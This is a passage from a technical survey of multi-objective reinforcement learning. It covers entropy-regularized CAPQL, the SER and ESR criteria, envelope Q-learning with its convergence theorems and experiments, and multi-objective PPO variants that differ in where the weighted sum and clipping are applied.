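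$H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero when the policy always takes one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

Entropy breaks ties because it is strictly concave: the average of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies. Suppose two policies tie for best but differ in some state the agent visits. A policy that averages their action probabilities in that state would earn the same weighted reward there and a larger bonus, so neither could have been the best. The best policy is therefore unique. Lu and colleagues also prove that its value vector changes continuously with $\mathbf{w}$, which removes the jumps.

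The effect is easy to compute if the agent chooses once between A, B and C. The best policy then gives each option a probability proportional to $\exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r} / \alpha)$, with these expected returns:

| Weight $w$ | No bonus | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any point from A to C | (5.00, 5.00) | (4.84, 4.84) | (4.71, 4.71) |
| 0.51 | (10, 0) | (8.81, 1.19) | (5.27, 4.42) | (4.78, 4.64) |
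| 0.6 | (10, 0) | (10.00, 0.00) | (8.30, 1.49) | (5.42, 4.01) |
| 1 | (10, 0) | (10.00, 0.00) | (9.98, 0.01) | (7.80, 1.78) |

With a small bonus, the returns stay close to the true front, but nearly the whole trade-off happens between weights of about 0.48 and 0.52. A large bonus spreads the trade-off over a wider range of weights but biases the policy. At $\alpha = 5$, the agent often picks B even though B is dominated, and a user who cares only about the first objective gets 7.80 instead of the possible 10. CAPQL covers the whole front of the problem with the bonus added, and that front is close to the original only when $\alpha$ is small.

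Some of this bias arises because the entropy bonus rewards the agent for randomizing in every state. According to Li and colleagues' result, a policy between two neighbouring corners usually needs to randomize in only one state.

Lu and colleagues tested CAPQL on four simulated robots, with separate rewards for goals such as moving forward and saving effort. They trained each method with five random seeds and measured its average weighted return at ten randomly drawn weight vectors. CAPQL scored higher than the methods of Abels and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues on all four robots, and learned faster. This may be partly because the two older methods had to choose from a few fixed values for each joint. The fairer comparison is with a version of Yang and colleagues' method adapted to continuous actions, which CAPQL also outperformed, with much less variation between seeds.

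The bonus needed tuning for each robot, from 0.005 for the humanoid to 0.2 for the one-legged hopper. On the hopper, larger bonuses made learning faster and steadier, but a bonus of 0.8 lowered final performance. The tests used only weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a central direction, which kept every weight positive and left out the extreme preferences, where the bias in the table above is largest. They also measured only the policy's weighted return, so the evidence that CAPQL can select points along a flat face comes from the two-state example. In that example, a bonus of 0.1 removed most of the fluctuations, and a bonus of 0.5 gave a nearly perfect estimate of the front with the bonus added.

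### Average outcomes and single episodes

Whether the coin is really better than B depends on when the user judges the result. Let $u$ be the user's utility function, which turns a vector of outcomes into one number. The scalarized expected return (SER) applies it to the average return vector, and the expected scalarized return (ESR) applies it to each episode and then averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SER}(\pi) = u\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{G}]\big), \qquad \mathrm{ESR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

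SER and ESR are equal for a linear utility, as Hayes and colleagues point out, but they can rank policies differently for a non-linear one. A user who judges an outcome by its worse objective has the utility $u(x, y) = \min(x, y)$. The coin averages (5, 5), so its SER is 5. But every episode ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), which both have a utility of 0, so its ESR is 0. B always gives (4, 4), so its SER and ESR are both 4.

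The machine with the "run" and "stop" actions shows that even two policies with the same value vector can have different ESRs:

| Policy | Value vector | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin between A and C before each episode | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Stop with probability 1/11 at each step, otherwise run | (5, 5) | 5 | 2.3 |
| Always compromise (B) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Run for seven steps, then stop | (5.2, 4.8) | 4.8 | 4.8 |

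The proof of convexity uses only averages, so the first two policies are interchangeable in it. They differ under ESR because stopping at a random time leaves some episodes with a reasonable amount of both objectives. The last policy is deterministic and does best under ESR, but it has to count its steps, so it is not stationary. It works only because the machine can divide one episode between two actions. If A, B and C were single irreversible choices, B would have the highest ESR.

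Tossing a coin between two policies can never raise ESR above that of the better one. Each episode follows one policy or the other, so the mixture's ESR is just the average of theirs:

$$\mathrm{ESR}(\text{mixture}) = p\,\mathrm{ESR}(A) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{ESR}(C)$$

Randomizing therefore gets around concavity for users who judge by averages. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) cites earlier advice to use SER when a policy will run many times and its returns accumulate. A delivery company that pays one fuel bill for thousands of trips fits that description. Medical treatment does not, according to *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), because each patient cares about their own balance of cure and side effects, not the average across patients. *It's a matter of timescale*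 (2026) adds that ESR matters when the utility function represents risk or fairness. SER is still the more common criterion in multi-objective reinforcement learning, according to Hayes and colleagues.

### Objections to randomized policies

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* gives the example of a hydroelectric plant whose operator does not want a policy that might drain the reservoir, even if that policy is optimal. Good results in other episodes would not make up for the disaster in nearby towns. This is a strong objection to choosing between policies at random when one of them is dangerous. But a deterministic policy can also drain the reservoir if too little rain falls, so banning randomization does not remove the risk. A utility function that is applied to each episode and heavily penalizes an empty reservoir would account for the risk whether it came from the policy or the weather.

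Grand-Clément raises a different problem, which remains even when every possible action is safe. A randomized treatment policy may give different treatments to two patients in the same condition, and a doctor would have to explain that a random number generator made part of the decision. He adds that such policies can be hard to justify to the practitioners who must use them.

If the operator or the doctor requires a deterministic policy, the Pareto front can again have concave parts, and maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives will not find the policies there.

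## Learning action values for every weight vector: envelope Q-learning

Some users do have linear preferences. For them, the remaining problem is to learn the best policy for every weight vector with a single network. Abels and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both start from Q-learning. After each step, the program moves its estimate $Q(s, a)$ towards a target that combines the reward with the discounted estimate for the best next action:

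$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Researchers call this a bootstrap target because it uses one estimate to correct another. Repeated updates carry information about a distant reward back to earlier states, one step at a time.

### A vector of values for each action

The simplest extension to several objectives is to learn a separate Q-function for each one and combine them with the user's weights. Suppose one action leads to a choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and another leads to (6, 6). For the first action, both Q-functions predict 10, because each is learned as if the agent will pursue only that objective afterward. The combined estimate of (10, 10) beats (6, 6) at every weight, but no policy can achieve it. At equal weights, the agent takes the first action and gets a weighted sum of 5, when the second would have given it 6. Abels and colleagues tested a baseline of this kind,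 which performed poorly, and they conclude that it can work only when one objective outweighs all the others.

Their conditioned network instead outputs a whole vector $\mathbf{Q}(s, a, \mathbf{w})$ for each action. The target uses the same weights throughout:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w})$$

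The weights determine which next action is best, and the target includes that action's whole value vector. The target's components therefore all describe the same future behaviour, which the separate Q-functions did not guarantee.

Abels and colleagues tested the network on Minecart, a problem they designed. A cart digs up two kinds of ore, carries them back to its base to sell, and burns fuel on the way. The weights act as current prices, and each of seven policies is optimal for some range of prices. They measured regret, the gap between the best possible weighted return and the one the agent achieves. When prices drifted continually, the conditioned network had an average regret of 0.222 over ten runs. An ordinary network that received no weights as input and kept retraining on the current prices had a regret of 0.398, because it settled on one policy and used it whatever the prices were.

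When the weights changed abruptly every 50,000 steps, a conditioned network trained only on the current weights forgot what it had learned for earlier ones, and its regret of 0.347 was worse than the ordinary network's 0.324. Abels and colleagues therefore calculate the error on each transition for both the current weight vector and a random earlier one, then average the two errors. This reduced regret to 0.253.

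They also tried a version that outputs only the weighted sum, one number per action. With drifting prices, its regret was 0.435, compared with 0.278 for a vector version that chose its training weights the same way. They attribute part of the difference to losing the structure in the reward vector.

### Searching the estimates for other weights

The conditioned update ignores anything the network has learned for other weight vectors. Yang and colleagues change this by maximizing over the next action and over other weight vectors $\mathbf{w}'$ together:

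$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\, \mathbf{w}'} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}')$$

The target still uses the candidate with the highest weighted sum under the current weights $\mathbf{w}$, and the other weight vectors only supply more candidates. For each $\mathbf{w}$, the chosen candidate lies on the outer boundary, or envelope, of all the estimates for the next state, which gives envelope Q-learning its name.

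Suppose the current weights are (0.8, 0.2), the reward is (1, 0) and the discount factor is 0.9. For these weights, the network's best estimate at the next state is (3, 3), with a weighted sum of 3. The conditioned update gives the target

$$(1, 0) + 0.9 \times (3, 3) = (3.7,\; 2.7)$$

which is worth 3.5. But the network also has an estimate of (8, 0) for other weights, and under the current weights that vector is worth 6.4. The envelope update uses it instead:

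$$(1, 0) + 0.9 \times (8, 0) = (8.2,\; 0)$$

This target is worth 6.56. If the other weights are (0.2, 0.8), the network has learned two useful solutions but assigned each to the wrong user. The envelope update corrects both:

| Weights | Current estimate | Conditioned target | Envelope target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (3, 3) | (3.7, 2.7), worth 3.5 | (8.2, 0), worth 6.56 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (8, 0) | (8.2, 0), worth 1.64 | (3.7, 2.7), worth 2.9 |

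Borrowing is valid because the weights affect the agent's choices but not how the environment responds. If some policy actually earns (8, 0) from the next state, the agent can follow that policy and get the same return whatever the user's weights are. The conditioned update can also reach this value, but only through updates made for (0.8, 0.2), working back from the end of the route.

The search requires vector outputs. A network with one output per action would give only 1.6 for the (8, 0) policy, its value at weights (0.2, 0.8). The search could not work out from that number alone that the same policy has a value of 6.4 at (0.8, 0.2).

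Once every estimate is correct, the search makes no difference, because the estimate for $\mathbf{w}$ already describes the best policy for $\mathbf{w}$ and no other candidate can score higher. The two updates therefore have the same solution, and any advantage of the envelope update is in how quickly and reliably the network reaches it.

### The training loop

Yang and colleagues turn the update into the following algorithm:

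1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$.
2. At each step, the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the action with the highest $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s, a, \mathbf{w})$. The program saves the state, action, reward vector and next state in a replay buffer, a memory of past transitions.
3. For each update, the program samples a batch of transitions from the buffer, draws a fresh set $W$ of weight vectors, and pairs every transition with every weight vector.
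4. It computes an envelope target for each pair, searching over all actions and all $\mathbf{w}'$ in $W$. If the transition ended the episode, the target is just the reward.
5. It adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the targets.

With a batch of 32 transitions and 32 weight vectors, one update has 1,024 targets. If there are two actions, the program chooses each target from 64 candidates. The computation is manageable because all the weight vectors share the same candidates at a given next state. When the agent acts, it uses only the estimates for the weights it has received and doesn't search over $\mathbf{w}'$, so training has to associate each good solution with the right weights.

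The training error combines two losses. The first is the squared distance between the target vector and the estimate, and the second is the difference between their weighted sums:

$$L^A = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{Q}(s, a, \mathbf{w}) \rVert^2\right], \qquad L^B = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lvert \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s, a, \mathbf{w}) \rvert\,\right]$$

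With weights (0.8, 0.2), the target (8.2, 0) and the estimate (7.2, 4) both have a weighted sum of 6.56. The estimate's $L^B$ is therefore zero, although it predicts 4 for an objective on which the agent will get nothing. Its $L^A$ is $1^2 + 4^2 = 17$.

$L^A$ asks for the right vector but is hard to minimize. The best solution can jump from one vector to a very different one as the weights change slightly, so the error surface is rough, with many local minima. $L^B$ has fewer local minima, but so many vectors share the right weighted sum that its surface is too flat to guide training by itself. Yang and colleagues minimize

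$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, L^A + \lambda\, L^B$$

and raise $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1. Training first pulls the estimates towards realistic return vectors, then concentrates on their weighted sums. This is a form of homotopy optimization, which turns one problem slowly into another and starts each stage from the previous solution.

The gradual shift is risky because an error that $L^B$ misses can still affect other weights. Under (0.2, 0.8), the false estimate (7.2, 4) is worth 4.64, while the best available vector, (3.7, 2.7), is worth 2.9. When the program updates an earlier state for those weights, the search will select the false estimate. By the end of training, when $\lambda$ is 1, the loss no longer penalizes this kind of error directly.

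### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the operation that replaces every estimate with its envelope target, averaged over possible next states. Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of estimates by the largest difference in weighted sum at any state, action and weight vector:

$$d(\mathbf{Q}, \mathbf{Q}') = \sup_{s,\, a,\, \mathbf{w}} \left| \mathbf{w} \cdot \big(\mathbf{Q}(s, a, \mathbf{w}) - \mathbf{Q}'(s, a, \mathbf{w})\big) \right|$$

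They state three theorems. In the first, $\mathbf{Q}^*$ contains the value vector of the best policy for each weight vector after each state and action, and it is a fixed point, meaning that $\mathcal{T}\mathbf{Q}^* = \mathbf{Q}^*$. The second says that $\mathcal{T}$ is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two sets of estimates leaves them at most $\gamma$ times as far apart as before. According to the third, applying $\mathcal{T}$ repeatedly makes the distance to $\mathbf{Q}^*$ converge to zero from any starting point. With a discount factor of 0.9, 22 applications would reduce the distance to less than a tenth of its initial value.

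The distance $d$ is only a pseudo-metric, because two different sets of estimates can be at distance zero. The vectors (8.2, 0) and (7.2, 4) have the same weighted sum at (0.8, 0.2), so $d$ treats them as identical there. The theorems guarantee that the user gets the highest possible weighted sum, but not that the network converges to a particular vector. Repeating the update exactly would eventually remove impossible vectors such as (7.2, 4), because each round discounts the influence of the starting estimates. It would not choose between real policies that tie, such as (10, 0) and (0, 10) at equal weights. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), which uses envelope Q-learning to control communication networks, describes the fixed point as unique, but only its weighted sums are unique.

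The second theorem is also too broad as stated. For example, two sets of estimates could both be correct, except that one has (7.2, 4) instead of (8.2, 0) at weights (0.8, 0.2). The distance between them is zero, so a contraction would have to keep it at zero. But when $\mathcal{T}$ updates an earlier state for weights (0.2, 0.8), it uses a vector worth 4.64 from one set and a vector worth 2.9 from the other. After discounting, the results differ by about 1.57. The proof doesn't cover this case because $d$ compares each vector only under its own weights, while the envelope search also scores it under other weights.

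The third theorem's conclusion still holds. After one complete application of $\mathcal{T}$, the new estimate for any $\mathbf{w}'$ consists of a reward and next-state vectors that the update for $\mathbf{w}$ could also have selected. Since the update for $\mathbf{w}$ selects the vectors that score highest under $\mathbf{w}$, its estimate now scores at least as high under $\mathbf{w}$ as any other. From the second application on, searching over $\mathbf{w}'$ no longer changes any weighted sum. The update for each weight vector is then the ordinary single-objective one, and the error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each time.

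With exact, complete updates, then, the envelope search matters only in the first round. It can help in practice because a program updates only a few states and weight vectors at a time, and a network may be accurate for some weights long before others. The theorems do not measure how much this helps or cover the errors that a neural network introduces.

### The 2019 experiments

Yang and colleagues ran experiments in four domains. The first was Deep Sea Treasure with a convex front. In the second, Fruit Tree Navigation, the agent descends a binary tree, going left or right at each branch, until it reaches a fruit with given amounts of six nutrients. Every fruit is the best choice for some weight vector, so a tree of depth 6 has 64 solutions to learn. The third was a simulated restaurant-booking dialogue that balanced success (a reward of 20) against brevity (a penalty of 1 per turn). The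 fourth was the first stage of *Super Mario Bros.*, with separate rewards for moving forward, saving time, staying alive, collecting coins and defeating enemies.

They introduced two measures. The coverage ratio compares the set of returns that the agent achieves with the true CCS. Precision is the share of the agent's solutions that belong to the CCS, within a tolerance, and recall is the share of the CCS that the agent has found:

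$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that finds ten solutions, eight of which belong to a CCS of 16, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and a coverage ratio of about 0.62.

Adaptation error is the average relative loss when the agent receives a particular weight vector:

$$\mathrm{AE} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\frac{\left|\,\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}(\mathbf{w}) - \max_{\mathbf{v}' \in \mathrm{CCS}} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}'\,\right|}{\max_{\mathbf{v}' \in \mathrm{CCS}} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}'}\right]$$

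Here $\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{w})$ is the return that the agent obtains with weights $\mathbf{w}$. An agent that has learned every solution but matches them to the wrong weights can have a perfect coverage ratio and a large adaptation error. Adaptation error is awkward to use on Deep Sea Treasure because the best weighted return changes from negative to positive as the weight on treasure rises, and when that return is near zero, a small loss becomes a huge relative error.

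There were three baselines. The first was the fitted Q-iteration of Castelletti and colleagues. The second was a conditioned network with optimistic linear support, a procedure that picks the next weight vector to train on. Yang and colleagues call the third "Scalarized" and describe it as equivalent to the method of Abels and colleagues. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs:

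| Method | Fruit Tree, coverage ratio | Fruit Tree, adaptation error | Dialogue, average utility | SuperMario, average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | 0.197 ± 0.000 | 0.176 ± 0.001 | 2.17 ± 0.21 | – |
| Optimistic linear support | – | – | 2.53 ± 0.22 | – |
| Scalarized | 0.914 ± 0.044 | 0.016 ± 0.005 | 2.38 ± 0.22 | 162.7 ± 77.7 |
| Envelope | 0.987 ± 0.021 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 2.65 ± 0.22 | 321.2 ± 146.9 |

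On Deep Sea Treasure, the scalarized and envelope methods both found nearly all the solutions, with coverage ratios of 0.989 and 0.994. The difference is clearer on Fruit Tree. Precision there is always 1, so the coverage ratios mean that the envelope method found about 62 of the 64 fruits and the scalarized method found about 54.

The other two results are weaker. Yang and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 against the scalarized baseline on Fruit Tree, dialogue and SuperMario. A two-sided version of their unpaired t-test, applied to the published means and standard deviations, gives about 0.01 for Fruit Tree coverage but 0.09 for dialogue and 0.07 for SuperMario. In the dialogue task, an ordinary policy trained for a fixed weight of 0.8 on brevity averaged a utility of 2.53 across all preferences, which was better than the scalarized conditioned network and close to the envelope method.

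The envelope agent's advantage in SuperMario also depended on the weights. With equal weights on forward movement and time, it scored 600.9 ± 114.9 and the baseline scored 317.1 ± 123.7. With equal weights on all five objectives, the scores were nearly the same, at 319.7 ± 34.4 and 301.7 ± 49.2. In this domain, both agents used versions of A3C instead of Q-learning. A3C is an actor-critic method in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value.

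### Where the improvement came from

The methods compared differ in more than the search over weights. According to the appendix, the scalarized baseline outputs a single number per action, unlike the network of Abels and colleagues, who had already found that outputting a vector makes a large difference on its own.

In the Fruit Tree experiments, Yang and colleagues varied the number of weight vectors per update, which provides a useful check. With only one, the set $W$ contains just the current weights, so there are no other estimates to search and the envelope update is the same as the conditioned update.

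| Tree depth | Weight vectors per update | Coverage ratio, scalarized | Coverage ratio, envelope | Adaptation error, scalarized | Adaptation error, envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.924 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 128 | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.585 | 0.600 | 0.167 | 0.058 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.672 | 0.820 | 0.059 | 0.023 |

(The appendix reports adaptation quality, which equals $1/(1 + 10 \times \mathrm{AE})$; the errors here are converted from it.)

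With one weight vector, the search could not have contributed, but the envelope method was already far ahead of the baseline on coverage at depth 6, and its adaptation error at depth 7 was about a third of the baseline's. These gains must have another source, probably the vector outputs or the different loss. The best evidence for the search is coverage at depth 7, where the methods were almost level with one weight vector and 0.148 apart with 128. But at depth 6 the coverage gap shrank as the number of weight vectors grew. Training a vector network with and without the search would isolate the effect of the search, but the 2019 experiments did not include that comparison.

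### Later comparisons

Newer benchmarks have been less favourable. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods on tasks where the environment varies. On its lunar-landing task, envelope Q-learning had the lowest hypervolume of six methods, at 4.14 ± 0.65 (in units of 10⁸). GPI-LS, a newer value-based method that also selects its training weights, reached 9.08 ± 0.55. Their expected utilities were −25.3 and 9.4, respectively. On a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, however, their hypervolumes differed by less than the reported spread, at 1.48 ± 0.24 and 1.45 ± 0.19 (in units of 10⁶). A low score on this benchmark may reflect difficulty with unfamiliar environments as well as with unfamiliar weights.

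*GraphAllocBench* keeps the environment fixed within each problem and asks the agent to allocate a city's resources. It tuned envelope Q-learning separately for each of 16 problems and trained it with five random seeds, but envelope Q-learning had the highest hypervolume on only one problem. Envelope Q-learning relies on weighted sums, which puts it at a disadvantage on the problems with concave fronts, whereas the benchmark's own method uses a non-linear scoring rule. That does not explain the result on the simplest problem, which has a smooth convex front. Envelope Q-learning covered 0.889 of the ideal hypervolume on that problem, while the other three methods covered between 0.973 and 1.

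PD-MORL, another value-based method in the comparison, had a higher hypervolume than envelope Q-learning on ten of the 16 problems and a lower one on six. Results often varied widely between seeds. On one problem with oscillating objectives, envelope Q-learning averaged 0.459 with a standard deviation of 0.246. *GraphAllocBench* advises reading the individual comparisons as trends. The two benchmarks make envelope Q-learning a useful baseline, but they do not show that it still leads as it did in 2019.

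### Limits of the envelope update

The update works only for linear utilities and, like other methods based on a weighted sum, cannot reach concave parts of the front.

Searching a random set $W$ instead of all weight vectors is a milder limitation. $W$ may omit the weights whose estimate would have helped, especially with six objectives and only 32 samples. But it always contains the current weights, so at worst the update is an ordinary conditioned update.

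A larger set can also worsen overestimation. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high because it favours those with positive errors. If two candidates are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors, the larger estimate will be too high by about 0.56 standard deviations on average. With 64 such candidates, this rises to about 2.3. The errors in a single network are not independent, so the real effect should be smaller, but each added weight vector still makes it more likely that the search will pick an overestimate. The error then spreads to earlier states through the target.

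Abels and colleagues found that the same kind of selection failed in a method that stored several networks and started from the one that predicted the highest weighted return. When the weights changed often, the method discarded accurate new policies in favour of older ones with inflated estimates. Its regret was 0.718, compared with 0.398 for the network that ignored the weights.

To reduce overestimation, Yang and colleagues use double Q-learning, a standard method that chooses the best candidate with one network and takes its value from a second, less frequently updated network. They do not report how much overestimation remains. On Deep Sea Treasure, the envelope network predicted returns less accurately than the scalarized baseline, scoring 0.850 against 0.950 out of 1, even though both agents behaved almost perfectly. On the depth-6 fruit tree with 32 weight vectors, it predicted them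 more accurately, scoring 0.851 against 0.799. These scores do not distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

*From Intents to Actions* argues that relying on a single agent leads to poor coverage and inefficient learning, because the agent has to explore every combination of state, action and preference. Pairing old transitions with new weights reduces the experience needed, but it can't supply information about states the agent has never visited.

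The search over actions is a further constraint, because the program has to compare them all. This is easy with the four moves of Deep Sea Treasure, but a robot with six joints and seven settings per joint has $7^6 = 117{,}649$ possible actions, and joints that move continuously have infinitely many. Some large problems can be split into smaller ones. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Mesh Refinement* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) treats each element of a simulation grid as an agent that can refine itself, merge with its neighbours or do nothing. The total value is the sum of one value per element, so each element can find its own best action, and the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of elements.

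That decomposition requires the total value to split into separate parts, which may not be possible for the joints of a walking robot. The A3C version of the envelope method instead avoids the search over actions by using a separate actor network to output the action probabilities. The critic's target is then computed by searching only over weight vectors.

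## Policy-gradient methods and network designs for continuous control

Policy-gradient methods train an actor network to choose actions directly, which avoids the search over actions. For a robot joint, which can apply any torque within a range, the actor usually outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the agent draws a torque from it. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

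Most of the methods below use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. Let $A$ be the advantage of an action, meaning how much better the return was than the critic expected in that state. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

$$L(A) = \min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})}$$

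The clip function keeps $\rho$ within $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the PPO objective stops increasing once a good action becomes 20% more likely than before, or a bad action 20% less likely.

### Multi-objective PPO, step by step

MOPPO, one of the designs in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extends PPO to several objectives as follows:

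1. The program draws a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ at random.
2. The agent acts with the policy $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$, and the program records the states, actions and reward vectors.
3. The critic estimates a vector $\mathbf{V}(s, \mathbf{w})$, with one expected return per objective. These returns are unweighted, but the critic still needs $\mathbf{w}$ as an input because the weights affect how the agent will behave.
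4. The program subtracts the critic's estimates from the returns that followed each action, which gives one advantage per objective.
5. It takes the weighted sum of these advantages.
6. It updates the actor with the clipped objective and trains the critic on the observed returns, usually in several passes over the same data. Then it discards the data and starts again.

If the critic expects returns of (10, 5) and the agent gets (12, 4), the advantages are (2, −1). With weights (0.8, 0.2), their weighted sum is 1.4, so the update makes the action more likely. With weights (0.2, 0.8), the sum is −0.4, so the update makes the same action less likely.

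PPO can't simply pair old transitions with new weights, as envelope Q-learning does, because its advantages apply to the policy under the weights used when the transitions were collected. It therefore needs more experience, but processes it quickly. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* reports that PD-MORL, a value-based method, took about four days to train on 10 million steps of a humanoid task, while two PPO methods each took less than a day to train on 120 million.

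### Where to take the weighted sum

The program can also take the weighted sum earlier or later. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, compare three options:

| Level of the weighted sum | Critic's output | What PPO clips |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | One value | One combined advantage |
| Advantage | One value per objective | One combined advantage |
| Loss | One value per objective | Each objective's advantage separately |

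In principle, applying the preference weights to the rewards gives the same update as applying them to the advantages. An advantage is a sum of rewards and critic estimates, so the order of weighting and adding does not matter if the single critic's estimate equals the weighted sum of the separate critics' estimates. Any difference in practice must come from critic errors or from how the program rescales the critics' outputs.

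The loss level differs because of clipping. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses it in a method called D3PO, short for decomposed, diversity-driven policy optimization. It gives the example of an action with advantages (1, −0.9) and equal weights, so the weighted sum is 0.05. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the action's probability up or down, for different values of the ratio $\rho$:

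| Ratio $\rho$ | Advantage level | Loss level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.45 |

Within the clipping range, the updates are identical. At a probability ratio of 1.3, PPO clips the first objective's term because the action is good for that objective and already much more likely than before. Only the second objective then affects the update, and it lowers the action's probability. At 0.7, only the first objective affects the update. The requested weights of (0.5, 0.5) therefore become, in effect, (0, 0.5) at 1.3 and (0.5, 0) at 0.7.

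The D3PO paper interprets the −0.45 as a valid learning signal that earlier weighting would have lost. But at equal weights this action is slightly good for the user, and the update makes it less likely. When objectives conflict, clipping them separately always pulls the policy back towards the clipping range, so it works more like a stricter limit on each update. That may well make training more stable, but it does not make the policy reflect the user's preferences more accurately.

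The same caution applies to the paper's main diagnostic. The paper reports that taking the weighted sum early cancels 50–65% of the total size of the advantages. In the example above, the sum cancels about 95%, which is correct because a user with equal weights is almost indifferent to the action.

### Normalization can change what a weight means

An objective with large rewards can dominate the weighted sum, so MOPPO divides each objective's advantage by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns. If that estimate is 10 for speed and 1 for energy, requested weights of 0.5 each become 0.05 for speed and 0.5 for energy in the original units, or about 9% and 91% of the total weight.

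This result is right if the user wants typical differences in speed and energy to matter equally, but wrong if the weights represent prices. The standard deviation also changes as the policy improves, so the same weight can represent different trade-offs at different points in training. Scales fixed before training would avoid this.

The program has to normalize each objective's advantages before weighting them. If it weights them first and every transition in a batch has the same $\mathbf{w}$, normalization removes the weight completely, so multiplying an objective's advantages by 0.9 gives the same result as multiplying them by 0.1. The D3PO paper is inconsistent about this order for one of its comparison methods. Its formula for the method normalizes before weighting, but its proof about the method assumes the opposite order.

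### Tests of the three levels

The D3PO paper compares its method with two alternatives on three simulated robots, using 1.5 million steps and five random seeds. All the robots have two objectives, such as speed and energy use for the humanoid. The table gives the hypervolume in units of 10⁵:

| Robot | Weighted sum, then clipping | Normalization, weighted sum, then clipping | Separate clipping, then weighted sum |
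|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 ± 0.17 | 2.67 ± 0.11 | 3.76 ± 0.11 |
| Hopper | 1.23 ± 0.03 | 1.25 ± 0.16 | 1.30 ± 0.03 |
| Ant | 1.53 ± 0.11 | 1.60 ± 0.19 | 1.91 ± 0.18 |

Separate clipping has the highest mean on every robot, although the differences on the hopper are small. The paper attributes most of the improvement to clipping, particularly on the humanoid. This matches the paper's results for the ant, but on the humanoid, normalization added more (1.17) than separate clipping (1.09).

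Huang and colleagues ran a much longer test, with 1.2 billion steps and three seeds per method. They trained humanoids to walk while following preferences over five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. A separate reward for walking as instructed had a fixed weight. They repeated the comparison in two software frameworks, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, which use different robots and motion data.

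To measure the response, they raised the weight of one style objective from 0.05 to 0.95 and reduced the others to match. The last two columns convert their average slopes into total changes over that range, with each objective's reward scaled from 0 to 1:

| Framework | Level | Hypervolume | Rise in the chosen objective | Average change in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Reward | 0.316 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
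| ProtoMotions | Advantage | 0.109 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| ProtoMotions | Loss | 0.103 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| MimicKit | Reward | 0.238 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| MimicKit | Advantage | 0.298 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| MimicKit | Loss | 0.290 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The advantage and loss levels gave nearly the same results in both frameworks, so clipping each objective separately made little difference here, contrary to what the D3PO results would suggest. Huang and colleagues also tested PCGrad in ProtoMotions. When the gradients of two objectives conflict, PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each before adding them. Its hypervolume was 0.104, also close to the other two.

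In ProtoMotions, the large gap is between methods with one critic and methods with several. The reward-level method also did much better at the walking task, scoring 0.761 against 0.409 for the advantage-level method. The two should be equivalent if their critics are accurate, so the methods with several critics may have learned less well in that framework, though the experiments do not isolate the cause.

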